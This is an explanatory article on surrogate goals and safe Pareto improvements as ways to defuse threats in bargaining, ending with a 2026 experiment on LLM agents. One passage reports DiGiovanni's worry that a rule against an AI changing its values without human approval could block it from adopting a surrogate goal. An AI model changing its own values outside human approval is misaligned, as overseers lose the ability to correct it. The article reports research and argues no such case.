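Oesterheld and colleagues were testing a different defence, surrogate goals, which make threats less harmful without making them less profitable. A surrogate goal is a harmless thing that an agent makes itself care about, so that threateners will target it instead of what the agent originally valued. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, hoping that Bob will threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

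Alice is as willing to give in as before, so she may still lose money. She benefits when she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, because the only result is a sphere.

Suppose the target in the extortion game refuses half of all threats because it sometimes doubts that the threatener is serious. It then loses 15 on average, and the threatener gains 2.5. Now suppose the target changes its utility function so that it dislikes the threatener burning 5 units of the threatener's own money as much as it dislikes losing 20 itself. If threateners switch to threatening to burn their own money, they still gain 2.5 on average, but the target's average material loss falls to 5. The table compares this with visible submission aversion.

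| Target's preferences | Loss to a strategic threatener | Loss to an unconditional threatener | Average loss if one in ten is unconditional | Strategic threatener's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 15 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Submission aversion | 0 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Surrogate goal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Submission aversion leaves the target better off on average unless more than a quarter of threateners are unconditional. But it makes strategic threateners worse off, so they have a reason to punish anyone who adopts it. Baumann points out that they would direct this punishment at Alice's original goals, since those are what she cares about when she decides whether to change. He suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying measures that hurt threateners, so that any punishment for those measures is directed at the surrogate goal instead.

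In some variants, a successful attack would benefit its target. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of maximizing the number of paperclips.

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni gives another example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, in which two sides bargain as before but agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They can do this without agreeing on what would be fair.

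Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply the idea to a game of chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, the darer gets 5 and the swerver gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Binding agreements, including payments between the players, can replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. Two darers then get −2 each, a lone darer still gets 5, a lone swerver gets 3, and two swervers get 4 each. Neither player does worse in any outcome, and each ranks gambles over the outcomes as before, so the players should make the same choices. This argument holds only if they ignore that a collision is now less damaging in absolute terms.

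### Whether threateners would aim at the surrogate

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes it is real. If Alice changes her preferences and Bob thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life as before. Baumann notes that this leaves her no worse off than if she had done nothing. But once she has changed her preferences, she has a reason to hide her dislike of the sphere, because people who know about it can use it against her. Baumann therefore advises announcing the change before making it, and thinks that artificial agents might be able to prove it by letting others simulate them.

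DiGiovanni suggests that an agent whose surrogate goal isn't perfectly credible can compensate by reducing what the threatener loses by carrying out the surrogate threat. In the example above, suppose a threatener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the target doesn't really care about burnt money, and so expects it to give in to a surrogate threat only 40 per cent of the time. If the threatener had to burn 5 units after a refusal, it would gain 1 on average, so it would prefer the original threat. If it had to burn only 2.5, it would again gain 2.5 on average.

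*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) explains that when a threatener would lose less by carrying out a threat, its bargaining position improves, so the target may have to pay more. In the Nash bargaining solution, when the threat is credible, the target pays half the difference between what it would lose if the threat were carried out and what the threatener would lose by carrying it out. In the extortion game this is (20 − 5)/2, or 7.5. If the threatener would lose only 2.5, the payment would rise to 8.75. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that the two sides may not know how attractive the surrogate threat is compared with the original one.

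Threateners also have to believe that having less to lose won't make the target bargain harder. If Alice started refusing more often because she remembered that the sphere was harmless, Bob would do better to threaten her life. DiGiovanni therefore treats it as an open question when an agent should adopt a surrogate goal. If it does so before settling how to respond to threats, it will choose those responses while it cares about the surrogate. He also warns that if developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, it might be unable to adopt a surrogate goal when no human is available.

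Yudkowsky objects that a surrogate goal wouldn't last. The target's average loss falls from 15 to 5 by its original preferences, but is still 15 by its new ones, because it now counts the burning of 5 units as a loss of 20. The target therefore has a reason to adopt a second surrogate to protect the first. A submission-averse agent has no such reason to change its new preference. Baumann replies that Alice could also make herself care about keeping her new utility function. He adds that an updateless agent could follow the policy of treating the sphere as a serious threat without changing its utility function.

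### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of a language model. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. They aimed to make models give in to the surrogate threats exactly as often as they normally gave in to the original ones.

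The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. This worked much less well than training GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses. A three-step method did almost as well as training. In separate requests, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, translates any such threat into the ordinary version, and responds to the translation. The third request doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that nobody will get hurt.

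Oesterheld and colleagues also checked whether the models had started to care about burnt money when there was no threat. In 1,216 scenarios without threats, the three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and training changed them by about 9.

The experiment used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and prompted them not to give in to pointless threats. More importantly, no real threatener took part, so the experiment shows that a system can respond to both threats alike, but it doesn't show that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless threat. The success of the three-step method also suggests that a surrogate goal doesn't require a new preference. The model that makes the final decision responds to what looks like an ordinary threat, and the concern about burnt money exists only in the instructions that connect the three steps.
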